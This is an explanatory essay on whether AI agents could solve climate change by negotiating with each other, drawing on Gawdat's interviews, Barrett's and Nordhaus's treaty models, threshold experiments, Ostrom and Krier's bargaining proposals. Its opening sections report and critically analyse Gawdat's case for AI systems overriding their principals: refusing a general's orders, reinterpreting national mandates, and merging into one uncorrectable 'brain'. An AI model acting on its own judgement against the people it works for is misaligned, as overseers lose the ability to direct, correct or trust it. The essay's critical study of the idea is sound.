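# Would AI systems solve climate change and other global problems by negotiating with each other?

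## The proposal and what it assumes

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect advanced AI systems to settle global problems by negotiating with each other. Wars, arms races and climate change persist in part because governments cannot reach agreements, or reach them and then break them. These writers argue that if each government handed its decisions to an AI system, the systems could negotiate directly, find terms that the governments had missed, and refuse any human order that would undermine the agreement.

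An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and can take actions such as sending messages or making offers. Its principal is the person, company or government it acts for, and its mandate is the goals and limits the principal gives it. For example, a trade ministry might tell its agent to bring steel tariffs below 5 per cent and to concede nothing on farm goods. The ministry is the principal, and the instruction is the mandate. An override occurs when an AI system refuses its principal's instruction, or acts against it, because it judges the instruction harmful.

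### Gawdat's scenario

Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, Google's division for long-shot projects, described the idea in *Ex-Google Officer on AI, Capitalism, and the Future of Humanity*, a May 2025 Info-Tech Research Group podcast interview with Geoff Nielson. He said that a general will one day tell his AI army to kill a million people, and the AI will ask why he is being so stupid, when "I can talk to the other AI in a microsecond and save everyone".

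That reply combines an override with an offer to negotiate. The scenario ends before the two systems trade anything or the general can respond.

Gawdat uses what he calls two dilemmas to explain how a general comes to command such an army. The first is the race to build AI. He describes it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if both had held back. Neither America nor China will slow down, for fear of the other, and the same is true of Google and OpenAI.

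Gawdat's "second dilemma" follows from that race. When one law firm starts to use AI, other firms must use it too or become irrelevant, and he expects the same of armies. Once one side uses AI for war-gaming and missile control, human officers on the other side cannot respond without AI of their own. That side then hands control to AI too, and countries that do not must attach themselves to one that has. Humans then no longer make the decisions. Gawdat calls this "the moment of our salvation", though many people regard it as the moment of greatest danger.

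His timeline varies during the interview. Early on, he puts the second dilemma 12 to 15 years away, but some ten minutes later he expects the complete handover in five to seven years, twelve at most. He calls the outcome inevitable several times, then tells Nielson that the word only expresses his conviction and that anyone who claims to know the future is "too arrogant".

A more serious problem than the dates is that the second dilemma depends on each side expecting its AI to fight for it. Law firms buy AI that helps their clients win, and a firm whose software settled cases on terms it judged fair to everyone would soon lose its clients. A general who foresaw the microsecond conversation between AIs would have a similar reason to hesitate before handing over control, or to insist on an AI that could not hold such a conversation. Gawdat partly concedes this when he says he sometimes worries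 that "the capitalists will hear me and change the tactics". He answers that the handover will happen anyway and that a superior intelligence will be benevolent by nature. His argument needs that second claim, because competition pushes leaders towards the most effective system they can get and, if they have the choice, towards one that obeys orders rather than one that might question them.

Gawdat went further in an August 2025 interview with Steven Bartlett on the podcast The Diary of a CEO (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025). Bartlett asked whether a Chinese AI leader would have different objectives from an American one. Gawdat replied that it would for a while, which is why he predicts a dystopia first, with superintelligent systems reporting to "stupid leaders". He predicts that those leaders will later delegate the important decisions to hold on to power, and that the systems will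 not regard themselves as belonging to a nation. He said that systems told to wipe out most of humanity would eventually conclude that the objective was wrong.

Gawdat also doubted that rival AIs would last. "I believe we will end up with one brain", he told Bartlett, and he urged governments to build it together as a "CERN of AI", after the physics laboratory that many countries fund and share. Bartlett had reached a similar view from a more pessimistic starting point, saying that if every country had its own AI leader, the world would be back in the same place of greed. So in Gawdat's forecast, negotiation between AIs is only temporary. A single system that governed the world would have no other AI to negotiate with, and the concern would then be whether people could correct it.

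Fortune (2025) covered the August interview mainly as a story about jobs and mentioned the replacement of "evil" government leaders as an additional point. Gawdat himself puts more emphasis on the leaders. According to the programme notes for The Diary Of CEO's *Tech Whistleblower* (2026), his return to the podcast in June 2026, the episode explains why the people in charge of AI are more dangerous than the technology.

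### From war to climate

Gawdat's microsecond story is about war. In the Info-Tech Research Group interview, he lists climate among the problems that abundant intelligence could fix, along with disease, poverty and energy. In the conversation with Bartlett, he treats climate as a question of money, citing a calculation that the world could combat climate change meaningfully with its entire military budget, which he puts at $2.4 to $2.7 trillion for 2024. In neither remark does he describe AI systems bargaining over emissions. Applying the war scenario to climate is a further step, and much of the scenario changes as a result.

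Refusal would achieve much less against climate change than against war. If an AI army declines to attack, the million people it would have killed live, so refusing achieves most of the goal. Greenhouse gases come from power stations, vehicles, farms and furnaces that keep running until somebody replaces them. An AI system in a ministry could perhaps block the permit for a new coal plant, but refusing permits would not close the existing ones.

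The second dilemma is also weaker for climate policy, where it gives governments little reason to let an AI system decide. An army that waits for human officers might lose a war in minutes, but a government that leaves climate policy to its ministers does not fall behind its rivals in that way.

Much of Gawdat's case against war is that leaders misjudge what is good for their own side. He asks Bartlett whether America would prosper more by spending a trillion dollars a year on war or on education, healthcare and the poor. If he is right, an AI system that gave its own government good advice could do a lot of good without defying anyone. Climate change is harder because it is a collective action problem. Every country would gain if all contributed, but each gains more by leaving the contribution to others.

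An example with invented numbers illustrates the difficulty. Suppose that each of ten countries can cut its emissions at a cost of 4, and that each cut is worth 1 to every one of the ten. If all of them cut, each country receives 10, pays 4 and comes out 6 ahead. If one country stays out while the other nine cut, it receives 9 and pays nothing, so it is 3 better off than if it had joined, and the other nine come out only 5 ahead. A country gains 3 by staying out however many of the others cut, so if every country acts on this reasoning, nobody cuts and everybody gets zero. Enjoying the benefit of others' contributions without contributing is called free-riding. The free-rider in this example has judged its own interests correctly, so a more capable adviser would also tell it not to cut.

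Governments have to deal with this at the Conference of the Parties (COP), the yearly meeting of nearly 200 countries under the 1992 United Nations climate convention. Indu Murthy and Pooja Verma of the Center for Study of Science, Technology and Policy, a think tank, explain how it works in Hindustan Times' *Square brackets and sleepless nights*. Countries negotiate through blocs, the largest of which, the G77 and China, represents more than 130 developing nations. In the first week, technical delegates go through draft texts on more than 100 agenda items and put unresolved wording in square brackets. Ministers arrive in the second week to take up what remains, mainly who pays, how much, and who must cut emissions fastest. Decisions require consensus, so one determined country can hold up the rest. Countries set out their emission cuts in national pledges, which they must renew and strengthen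 every five years. A collective review, also every five years, measures progress towards the goals of the 2015 Paris Agreement. COP decisions carry political weight, but no court can enforce most of them.

AI agents could speed up parts of these negotiations. Murthy and Verma name three ways negotiators break a deadlock: wording vague enough for opposing sides to interpret as they like, packages that link issues so that every bloc gains something, and exhaustion. Software does not get tired, and it could examine far more packages than diplomats can. Vague wording helped at COP28, where a standoff over "phasing out" fossil fuels ended when the parties settled on "transitioning away" from them, a phrase that each government could defend at home. But an agreement exact enough for machines to monitor would leave less room for interpretation, and some governments may sign only because they have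 that room.

### Three versions of the proposal

People who expect AI systems to solve global problems by negotiating with each other may have different arrangements in mind, and the differences matter most when what a government wants conflicts with the common good.

One arrangement uses faithful agents, which bargain for their governments. Each government writes a mandate, and its agent looks for the best deal the mandate allows. The gain comes from lower transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners, bargaining, and checking and enforcing a deal. The arrangement depends on obedience, because no government will let an agent bind it unless it expects the agent to stay within the mandate, and other governments will not trust the agent's word unless they think it speaks for its government. But a faithful agent also takes on its government's interests. In the ten-country example,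 it would free-ride whenever its government wanted to, and more skilfully than a diplomat would. It could improve matters by offering a conditional bargain (we cut if you cut), provided that the others had reason to believe the offer.

A neutral AI mediator would not work for any single government. Countries would tell it in confidence what they could afford and what they would never accept, and it would propose terms that they remained free to reject. People already play a similar role at the climate talks. In the second week, pairs of ministers, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, circulate compromise drafts, according to Hindustan Times. An AI mediator would decide nothing, so it would not need to defy anyone, but it also could not stop a country from walking out. It would need a reputation for impartiality, which could be hard to earn when so few firms build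 the systems. In The Singju Post's transcript, Gawdat agreed with Bartlett that five or six companies matter in language models, the text-producing systems that most of today's AI agents run on.

In Gawdat's version, the agents are independent and follow their own judgement of the common good. The AI army that phones the enemy is one example, and an AI leader that reinterprets its mandate is a less obvious one. When Bartlett suggested that voters in each country would ask for an AI that made their own country prosperous, Gawdat answered that true prosperity means prosperity for everyone on Earth. A government that asked for national prosperity and got the global kind would hardly think its agent had obeyed. The "one brain" is the extreme case, because there are no separate principals left to disobey.

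Faithful agents are useful only if they obey, while independent agents are useful only if they disobey at the right moments, so the same finding cannot support both. Suppose researchers ran a simulated climate summit and the AI agents defended every detail of their assigned countries' positions. That result should encourage anyone hoping for faithful agents and worry Gawdat. If the agents dropped their instructions to rescue the summit, the reverse would hold, and real governments would have good reason not to send them. Bargaining skill helps in either case, but it doesn't show what an agent will do when its principal orders it to defect.

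In principle, a compromise could be an agent that obeys every order except those on a short list of catastrophes. Any such list would include an order to kill a million people, but not an order to let coal output rise by 3 per cent this year. A climate agreement can still fail through a long series of lawful, unremarkable orders like the coal one.

### The chain of assumptions

Even if governments hand over their decisions, independent agents can lower emissions only if they find a deal, keep it, and refuse orders that would break it, and if people carry it out. The other two versions of the proposal depend on fewer of these conditions. Faithful agents don't need to refuse orders, but their deals last only as long as their governments want them to. A mediator helps find a deal and leaves the rest to the parties.

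A deal is easier to find in Gawdat's war example than in climate policy, because two armies have an obvious agreement available, which is that nobody attacks. Nearly 200 countries have no such obvious way to divide the cost of cutting emissions. Each country also has private information, meaning things it knows about its own costs, values or intentions that the others cannot check, and each has an incentive to exaggerate how much a cut would hurt. Fast communication does not remove that incentive, since an agent can send false claims just as quickly.

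Countries would have to keep the deal for decades. Fuel prices and governments will change over that time, and so will the agents, because a country can replace the system that negotiated the deal with a newer one that didn't. Each country would still face a temptation like the one in the ten-country example, where a country gains 3 more by leaving than by staying.

Refusal is useful only if it is selective. An agent willing to override an order to break the agreement may also be willing to override the agreement itself if it comes to judge the terms unjust or outdated, and its partners would have to consider that when deciding how much to rely on it. The government could also respond to a refusal. Gawdat's general can do little in the instant after his AI declines to attack, but a finance ministry whose agent blocks a fuel subsidy has months to retrain it, switch it off or go back to using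 civil servants.

People then have to carry out whatever the agents agree on. National governments must ratify a binding treaty before it takes effect. After that, legislatures have to approve the funding, utilities have to close plants and build new ones, and households have to accept different cars, boilers and bills. Gawdat's microsecond covers only the conversation between the two AIs.

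## Why countries free-ride on climate agreements

An AI agent that negotiates climate agreements for a country has the same reasons to hold back as the country does. In the ten-country example, the countries decided separately and each gained 3 by leaving the cuts to the others, so none of them cut emissions. Governments can instead sign a treaty whose members cut emissions together. Economists have worked out how many members such a treaty can keep when nobody can force a country to join or stay.

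### How large a treaty can get

Suppose 100 identical countries each choose whether to abate, which means cutting their greenhouse gas emissions below what they would otherwise be. Abatement costs a country 2.5 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. If all 100 abate, each receives 100, pays 2.5 and nets 97.5. If one country stops, it still receives 99 and pays nothing, so it gains 1.5. It would gain the same 1.5 however many others were abating, so when each country decides for itself, none abates and they all get 0.

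In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), the economist Scott Barrett added a treaty to this kind of game. Any country may join or stay out. Members jointly choose what is best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. Suppose three countries sign and abate, each receiving a benefit of 3 at a cost of 2.5, for a net gain of 0.5. If one of them leaves and stops abating, the other two would each receive only 2 at a cost of 2.5, so they stop too. The leaver ends up with 0 instead of 0.5, so it has a reason to stay.

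The treaty does not hold with a fourth member. Four abating countries net 1.5 each, but if one leaves, the other three still do better by abating than by stopping, so they continue and the leaver gets 3 without abating. No outsider wants to join a treaty of three, since it already gets 3 and would get 1.5 as a member. A treaty of three is therefore a self-enforcing agreement, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, so it holds without a higher authority.

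An agreement with three members achieves little. The members gain a net 0.5 each and the 97 outsiders gain 3 each, for a total of 292.5, or 3 per cent of the 9,750 that the world would gain if every country cut emissions. Each outsider gains six times as much as each member, so every country would prefer that three others sign.

In general, the number of countries that join is the cost of abatement divided by the benefit it brings to each country, rounded up to a whole number. Here that is 2.5 divided by 1, which rounds up to three. Barrett requires a number strictly greater than the ratio, which changes the result only when the ratio is a whole number. In the ten-country example the ratio is 4, so four members would only break even, and Barrett's version gives five. The rule does not depend on how many countries there are in the world.

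Under this rule, a large treaty can last only when countries gain little from it. Suppose that abatement cost 99.5 instead of 2.5. Countries would gain only if all 100 took part, and then only 0.5 each. A single departure would end the treaty, so all of them would stay. Barrett concludes that the world's 200 or so countries can sustain full cooperation through a self-enforcing treaty only when the total gains from cooperation are small. If abatement cost less than 1, each country would abate for its own sake, which is why cheaper clean technology matters so much. Barrett thinks the ozone layer was close to this case, because every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals that damage it even if no other country did.

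The model makes strong assumptions. The countries are identical, each abates fully or not at all, each additional country that abates adds the same benefit, and everyone knows all the costs and benefits. Members also comply with the treaty for as long as they belong to it. Barrett acknowledges that real countries differ and that he has little to say about partial cooperation.

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus relaxed one of the assumptions by letting countries choose how deeply to cut, with each further cut costing more than the last. He still found that treaties among identical countries were stable with only two or three members, and he reports that more detailed models of the world economy also produce small coalitions with modest cuts. He suggests that the 2014 climate agreement between China and the United States might be a real example of such a coalition. The exact number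 depends on assumptions about costs, and some other assumptions allow much larger treaties.

A country acting without a treaty counts only the damage its emissions do at home, and most of the damage happens elsewhere. Nordhaus also calculates that if each country's damage is proportional to the size of its economy, countries acting this way would on average set a carbon price at about 12 per cent of the price that would be best for the world.

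The early history of climate targets fits this account. A conference in Toronto concluded in 1988 that the world should cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent by 2005. Global emissions instead rose by 32 per cent up to 2004, according to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008). Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each promised to meet the Toronto target on their own, and none did. Canada ratified the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which required it to cut emissions by 6 per cent from the 1990 level, but in 2005 its emissions were about 30 per cent above that target. Countries can also miss targets for other reasons, such as a change of government or an unexpected economic boom, so these cases do not prove free-riding.

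### What better negotiators would leave unchanged

The treaty members in Barrett's model already negotiate perfectly. They find the best joint terms at no cost, have nothing to hide from each other, and never cheat while they are members. Faithful AI agents could hardly do better, yet the treaty in the model still has only three members. An agent told to maximise its country's payoff would leave a treaty of four, because its country would get 1.5 inside and 3 outside. Faster talks would only lead it to that decision sooner. Barrett (1999) makes the same point about people in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, writing that "even the cleverest of diplomats" cannot always secure the best outcome.

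Negotiating skill can still matter for other kinds of problems. When countries only need to settle on a common standard, for example, each wants to do what the others do, and good communication may be all they need. The argument also doesn't apply to an independent agent that counted the benefits to all 100 countries. That agent would abate, because the total benefit of 100 exceeds the cost of 2.5. But it would be spending its own country's money to benefit the other 99, and a government that wanted this could have given its diplomats the same instruction.

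Countries could deter free-riding by punishing those that cheat, since they meet every year. Game theorists have proved that any number of players can sustain full cooperation in a repeated game if they are patient enough. Suppose all 100 countries agree to abate until one stops, after which none will ever abate again. A country that stops gains 1.5 in the first year but loses 97.5 in every later year, so it will keep abating if it believes the threat.

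Barrett argues that a country considering cheating has little reason to believe the others' threat to punish it. Once it has cheated, the other 99 countries would each have to give up 97.5 a year to carry out the punishment. All of them would be better off if they met again, forgave the offender and started over. Barrett therefore looked for a milder punishment that countries would want to impose. Under a strategy called Getting-Even, the country that cheated has to abate for a period while the others hold back, and then everyone resumes abating.

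During that period, each of the other countries gets 1 from the offender's abatement. In a world of three countries, forgiving the offender at once would give each of the others only 0.5, so they prefer to punish. Forgiving would give each of them 1.5 in a world of four countries and 97.5 in a world of 100, while punishing would still give 1. The threat to punish is therefore credible only with three countries or fewer, the same limit as before.

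Gawdat's agents, which can talk in a microsecond, might make this problem worse. In Barrett's analysis, members' freedom to renegotiate limits the treaty. If members were sure to comply and could not reopen the terms, they could keep all 100 countries in by agreeing that everyone will stop cutting emissions as soon as anyone does. Agents that could reopen a treaty at any moment would have even more opportunities to call off a punishment. They would help more if they could make promises that nobody can take back. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* describes promises to match other countries' cuts as "cheap talk" when countries are free to renege.

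### Tariffs and side payments

The punishments in the repeated game are weak because countries can only punish each other by polluting, which also hurts the punishers. Nordhaus calls these internal penalties. An external penalty comes from another part of the countries' relations, such as trade, and changes the payoffs. Suppose the treaty's members put tariffs on an outsider's goods that reduce its payoff by 2. When the other 99 countries have joined, the last one gets 97 by staying out and 97.5 by joining, so it joins.

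In the climate club that Nordhaus proposes, members agree on a minimum domestic carbon price, for example $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, and each decides whether to reach it through a tax or tradable permits. They also charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. A tax on only the carbon in each imported product, which Nordhaus also considered, would miss most emissions. The United States, for instance, exports less than 1 per cent of the electricity it generates, so such a tax would barely affect its coal-fired power stations.

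Nordhaus tested the club in a model that divides the world into 15 regions. With a carbon price of $25 per ton and a tariff of 2 per cent, the United States would lose about $10 billion a year if it were the only region outside the club. Its extra emissions would do about $16 billion of damage to everyone else. The loss is enough to bring a country in if it exceeds what the country saves by not cutting emissions, even if it is smaller than the damage to others. Nordhaus found that fairly low tariffs attract high participation as long as the carbon price is no more than about $50 per ton.

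Another advantage of the tariffs over the threat to pollute is that, in the model, countries gain from imposing them and so have no reason to relent. In practice, a uniform tariff would conflict with existing trade law, so Nordhaus wants countries to amend that law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation against them. That would require another agreement, and countries that expect to pay the tariffs have good reason to oppose it.

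Trade threats have worked before. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, bans trade in ozone-depleting substances between members and non-members. When Russia threatened not to comply, the other members hinted at restricting its trade, and Barrett reports that the hint was enough to make Russia comply. In another case he describes, the United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, such as Florida citrus, less than a year before a presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect.

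Barrett is less confident that such threats would work for climate. Ozone-depleting chemicals are a narrow group of products, whereas making almost anything releases greenhouse gases. Sanctions would have to be very broad, they could hurt the countries that impose them, and they might damage the trading system. Nordhaus's answer to the last two points depends on the amended trade law and on members gaining from the tariffs. If outsiders retaliated anyway, members could lose that gain and become much less willing to enforce the club's rules.

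Side payments are a more familiar inducement, in which countries that gain a lot from abatement pay others to take part. For poor countries, this may be the only fair arrangement. Barrett argues that payments alone do almost nothing to overcome free-riding, because somebody still has to be made to pay. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries paid poor ones to give up ozone-depleting chemicals. The main difficulty was then getting rich countries to pay, rather than getting them to cut, and the threat of trade restrictions remained. Nordhaus accepts that payments can improve a treaty among very different countries.

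He also warns that they can make a treaty unstable. Suppose three regions divide a surplus of 300 by majority vote and first agree on 100 each. Two of them can then switch to a deal that gives them 110 each and leaves 80 for the third. The third can make one of those two a better offer, and so on without end. AI agents that searched quickly for good packages would find the breakaway deals just as quickly.

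### A known danger threshold

In all these examples, harm rises gradually, so a country that stops abating makes things only slightly worse for itself. But if there were a precise point beyond which catastrophe followed, and the other countries were doing just enough to avoid it, a country that dropped its share would bring the catastrophe on itself too. Each country would then want to do its part as long as the others did theirs. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and talking should help in this case.

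*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) tested how people behave when they face such a target. Students in 30 groups of six received €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player secretly chose to pay €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account, and the players could not talk. If a group collected €120, half of all its money, its players kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they risked losing all of that remaining money. The risk was 90 per cent for ten of the groups, 50 per cent for another ten and 10 per cent for the rest.

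Five of the ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, one did at 50 per cent, and none did at 10 per cent. The failures at 10 per cent made sense, because a fair share of the target was €20, while a player who paid nothing faced an expected loss of only €4. At 90 per cent the expected loss was €36, yet half of the groups still missed the target, even though they knew both the target and the risk.

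In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg added communication between players. Groups that knew the threshold almost always avoided catastrophe, even when they were unsure how bad it would be. But when players were unsure where the threshold lay, cooperation collapsed.

In a later experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg varied how uncertain the threshold was. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes the rules. Each player in a group of ten had €20 in savings and €11 to spend on poker chips that stood for abatement. A player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each player. If the group bought too few chips to reach the threshold, each player lost €15. The players first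 proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, neither of which was binding, and then chose once how many chips to buy.

| What players knew about the threshold | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150 chips | 80% |
| Between 145 and 155 | 40% |
| Between 140 and 160 | 0% |
| Between 135 and 165 | 0% |
| Between 100 and 200 | 0% |

The sudden drop follows from how much one more chip was worth to its buyer. To reach 150, the group needed some of the chips that cost €1. If the threshold lay anywhere between 140 and 160, each extra chip within that range cut the chance of catastrophe by a twentieth, which was worth €0.75 to the buyer. Adding the €0.05 return made the chip worth €0.80, less than it cost. When the range was narrowed to between 145 and 155, the same chip was worth about €1.55. Contributing therefore became the selfish choice somewhere between those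 two ranges, though six groups in ten still failed at the narrower one.

Knowledge of the climate is much less precise than that. Hurlstone and colleagues cite an estimate that puts the danger point for the large polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million of atmospheric carbon dioxide. That range extends about 22 per cent either side of its midpoint, compared with 7 per cent in the version of the experiment where every group was already failing.

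Hurlstone and colleagues also tested whether giving groups better information halfway through the game would help them avoid catastrophe. The 240 participants played in groups of six, and most began knowing only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some groups learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132. Learning the wider range did not help, while learning the narrower one increased contributions and lowered the chance of catastrophe, though the improvement was not statistically reliable. If AI systems could locate a dangerous threshold much more precisely than scientists can today, that might do more for a climate treaty than their skill at bargaining.

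Communication helped most when the threshold was clear. In an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, described by Hurlstone and colleagues, the software made three poor players pay the maximum in the first three rounds and three rich players pay nothing. The players then chose their own payments, and the rich kept paying much less than the poor. But when players could exchange pledges, the rich signalled that they would make up the difference, the poor trusted them, and the groups did much better. When the threshold was uncertain, players in these experiments tended to pledge less than they had proposed for the group, and then to pay less than they had pledged. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that communication encouraged cooperative players to keep going but did not sway the real free-riders.

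All of these players were spending small sums of their own and had no government to answer to, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to a real summit. AI agents in similar games may behave differently again. Games with equal players also leave out the differences in size between countries. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* points out that a very large emitter such as China or the United States could determine by itself whether the world crosses a threshold. Most countries could not, so they would still be tempted to free-ride.

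### Communities that manage shared resources

People often do better than these models predict. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed together, some for centuries, without selling them off or handing them to the state. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she described eight conditions that long-lasting arrangements tend to share. Governments might also be able to restrain themselves, but how far her examples apply to them depends on which of these conditions hold between states.

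| Ostrom's condition | Does it hold between states? |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | No. No country can shut another out of the atmosphere. |
| Rules that suit local circumstances | Partly. Each country writes its own pledge under the Paris Agreement. |
| Users help to make the rules | Yes. Decisions at the yearly climate conference need consensus. |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Partly. Countries review their collective progress every five years. |
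| Penalties that begin small and rise for repeat offenders | Hardly at all for emissions, though trade rules allow retaliation. |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | Weakly. No court can enforce most climate decisions. |
| Outside authorities let users organise themselves | Yes, but no outside authority can step in when they fail either. |
| Small groups organised within larger ones | Partly, through negotiating blocs and the European Union. |

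States come closest to meeting the conditions about making rules. They fall furthest short on exclusion and penalties, the conditions that would change the payoffs in the 100-country example. A village can fine a farmer who takes too much water, or cut off the supply, while everyone else goes on using the canal. *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas*, a background paper for the World Bank by Timothy Irwin, says that being able to punish defectors without giving up one's own cooperation helps cooperation last. Countries would need something like Nordhaus's tariffs to punish defectors this way.

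Barrett adds that Ostrom's communities were rarely as independent as they look. Ostrom opens her book with an inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where fishers worked out their own rules for sharing the fishing grounds. But national legislation had already authorized their cooperative to handle such matters. People can expect a local agreement to be enforced when a state backs it, whereas governments have no higher authority to enforce the agreements they make with each other.

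*Learning from regulatory failure* describes an experiment that suggests people easily overlook enforcement. Groups managed a shared pool of resources and could discuss how to do it. 96 per cent of them agreed on a conservation plan, but only about a third set up penalties for breaking it. Those groups had a higher median score, about 398 tokens against 358 for the rest. The groups chose whether to have penalties, so some of the difference may come from the kind of group that sets them up.

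AI agents could help with several of Ostrom's conditions, for instance by making monitoring cheaper or settling minor disputes before they reach ministers. Penalties are harder, because an agent can threaten a tariff only if its government has authorised one and will still be willing to impose it when the time comes.

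## Whether AI agents can find better deals

In Barrett's model, treaty members find the best joint terms without any time or effort, but real delegates have limited time and may miss some deals that would leave everyone better off. AI agents could find more of these deals even if they could not stop countries from free-riding. Faster agents should help a lot if the main obstacle is the effort of bargaining, but they may help much less if it is that each side hides information from the other.

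### Coase's argument and the delivery truck

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that people would bargain away harmful side effects such as pollution if bargaining cost nothing. Suppose a factory's smoke does $100 of damage a day to the laundry next door, and a filter would cost $60 a day. If the laundry has a right to clean air, the factory fits the filter, because that is cheaper than paying for the damage. If the factory has a right to pollute, the laundry can pay it $80 a day to fit the filter, and each comes out $20 ahead. The factory fits the filter either way, and the law affects only who pays for it. If the filter cost $150 a day, the smoke would continue under either rule, because the filter would cost more than the damage it prevented.

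Transaction costs can prevent the deal. When the factory has the right to pollute, a deal would give the two sides $40 a day to share. If lawyers and inspections cost $50 a day, the laundry puts up with the smoke. The costs rise quickly when thousands of neighbours have to find each other and agree, which is one reason governments regulate pollution instead.

Seb Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could bring these costs close to zero. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone will have an agent that has detailed information about their preferences and can negotiate with millions of other agents at once. Legal work that costs $10,000 today might then cost pennies.

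One of his examples is a delivery truck that could drive through a residential street where a family has a child with asthma. The family's agent therefore announces a high price for diesel vehicles that enter the street. While planning the route, the truck's agent compares this price with the cost of going another way. It then either pays a "clean air fee" to the family and their neighbours or takes the other route. If a neighbour is in labour and needs to get to hospital, everyone's agents drop the price or even make it negative, so that others clear the road for her.

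Negotiation between agents can produce better results than a simple rule. Suppose that the fumes from one truck do $6 of harm to the residents, whose agents ask for $6 to let it through. A truck that can take a detour for $4 will do so. A truck with an urgent delivery, for which the detour would cost $15, will pay the $6 and drive through. A ban would have stopped both trucks, and without any rule both would have driven through.

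But the residents' agents have no reason to ask for only $6. If they guess that the second truck's detour would cost $15, they can ask for $14. The truck's agent can reply that the detour would cost only $5. Each side may hold out for a better price until the delivery is late, even though any price between $6 and $15 would suit both.

Krier discusses airlines, which cannot tell a life-threatening peanut allergy from a mild one and so make one rule for everybody. He expects negotiations between agents to reflect how badly each passenger needs an exception. But a passenger with a mild allergy would do better with an agent that described it as severe.

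### Holdouts and starting rights

Krier does address the problem of people who demand too much. If a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street, any one of them could refuse until the developer paid an absurd sum. Krier's first solution is a bargaining club, in which each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept and software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. He writes that exaggerating would only risk losing the deal, because everyone receives the same final price whatever they entered.

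Whether that is right depends on how the software sets the price. Suppose that nine homeowners would each accept $10,000, the tenth needs $30,000, and the developer would pay up to $500,000 in total. If everyone gets the same price, it has to be at least $30,000 to satisfy them all. If one of the nine enters $25,000, nothing changes. But if the tenth enters $40,000, the price rises to $40,000 and the deal still goes through, so the person whose entry sets the price gains by exaggerating. The club could prevent this by fixing a price in advance. But if it fixed $25,000, the tenth homeowner would refuse and the project would not go ahead, even though it is worth $500,000 to the developer and would cost the homeowners only $120,000.

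Krier's second answer is to tax people on the value they claim. A homeowner who says a property is worth $10 million to block a development would pay tax on $10 million. At a rate of 1 per cent, the claim would cost $100,000 a year. He also wants any group that vetoes a project to compensate the people who lose from the veto, such as tenants who would have paid lower rents. A city could collect these payments, but no authority could collect them from a government that exaggerated the cost of closing its coal mines.

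Krier acknowledges other limits. People must agree on who holds which rights before they can trade them, and he leaves that choice to existing law and democratic politics. The choice affects which deals people make, as well as who pays. A poor farmer, for example, might sell the right to pollute his land cheaply because he needs cash, even if the pollution harms him greatly. Courts must also enforce the deals if, for instance, a trucking company refuses to pay the fee its agent accepted. Krier excludes risks such as man-made pandemics, which he thinks the state should prohibit rather than price.

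Who holds the rights when bargaining begins is a serious difficulty for climate change. In Krier's example of a street, the residents have a right to clean air, so the polluter has to pay them. He also describes 10,000 residents whose agents form a coalition in a nanosecond and name a price for accepting a factory's emissions. Each resident gains by joining because members get paid. Countries harmed by climate change cannot in practice make the emitters pay. If they want another country to emit less, they usually have to offer it something, and each of them gains by leaving the others to provide it.

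The enforcement problem is also harder between countries. Krier cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argues that rulers cannot credibly promise not to misuse their power later, because nobody above them can enforce the promise. Krier proposes publicly recorded deals and automated auditing as remedies. These could restrain a government at home, but at an international summit every party is a sovereign, with no higher authority to enforce a deal. Krier writes only that AI agents might "perhaps one day" help with disputes between states.

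One reader objected in a comment on Krier's essay that some transaction costs are useful. When a job application takes effort, sending one shows that the applicant is interested. AI can now tailor applications with almost no effort from the applicant, so employers receive many more of them and learn less from each. Climate negotiators might have a similar problem if every delegation could produce a thousand detailed proposals overnight.

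### Why hidden values block good deals

Even if talking were instant and free, each side would still have private information. Suppose one government offers to pay another to close a coal plant early. The government that owns the plant knows what closure would cost it, and the payer knows what closure would be worth to it. Each knows only that the other's figure is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1 billion. If closure costs the owner $400 million and is worth $600 million to the payer, any price between those figures would leave both better off.

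They could use a mediator, who asks each side for its figure in confidence. If the payer's figure is higher, the mediator sets a price halfway between the two. Honest reports would give a price of 0.5. But the payer can bring the price down by reporting a little less than 0.6. It risks losing the deal only if the owner's cost is close to 0.6, in which case the payer had little to gain anyway. The owner has the same reason to report a little more than 0.4.

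In one pattern of exaggeration, the payer reports two-thirds of its true value plus 1/12, the owner reports two-thirds of its true cost plus 1/4, and neither can do better by changing only its own report. In the example, the payer reports about 0.48 and the owner about 0.52, so the mediator finds no deal, even though a deal would have produced a gain of 0.2. If closure had been worth 0.8 to the payer, the payer would have reported about 0.62 and the deal would have gone through at a price of about 0.57.

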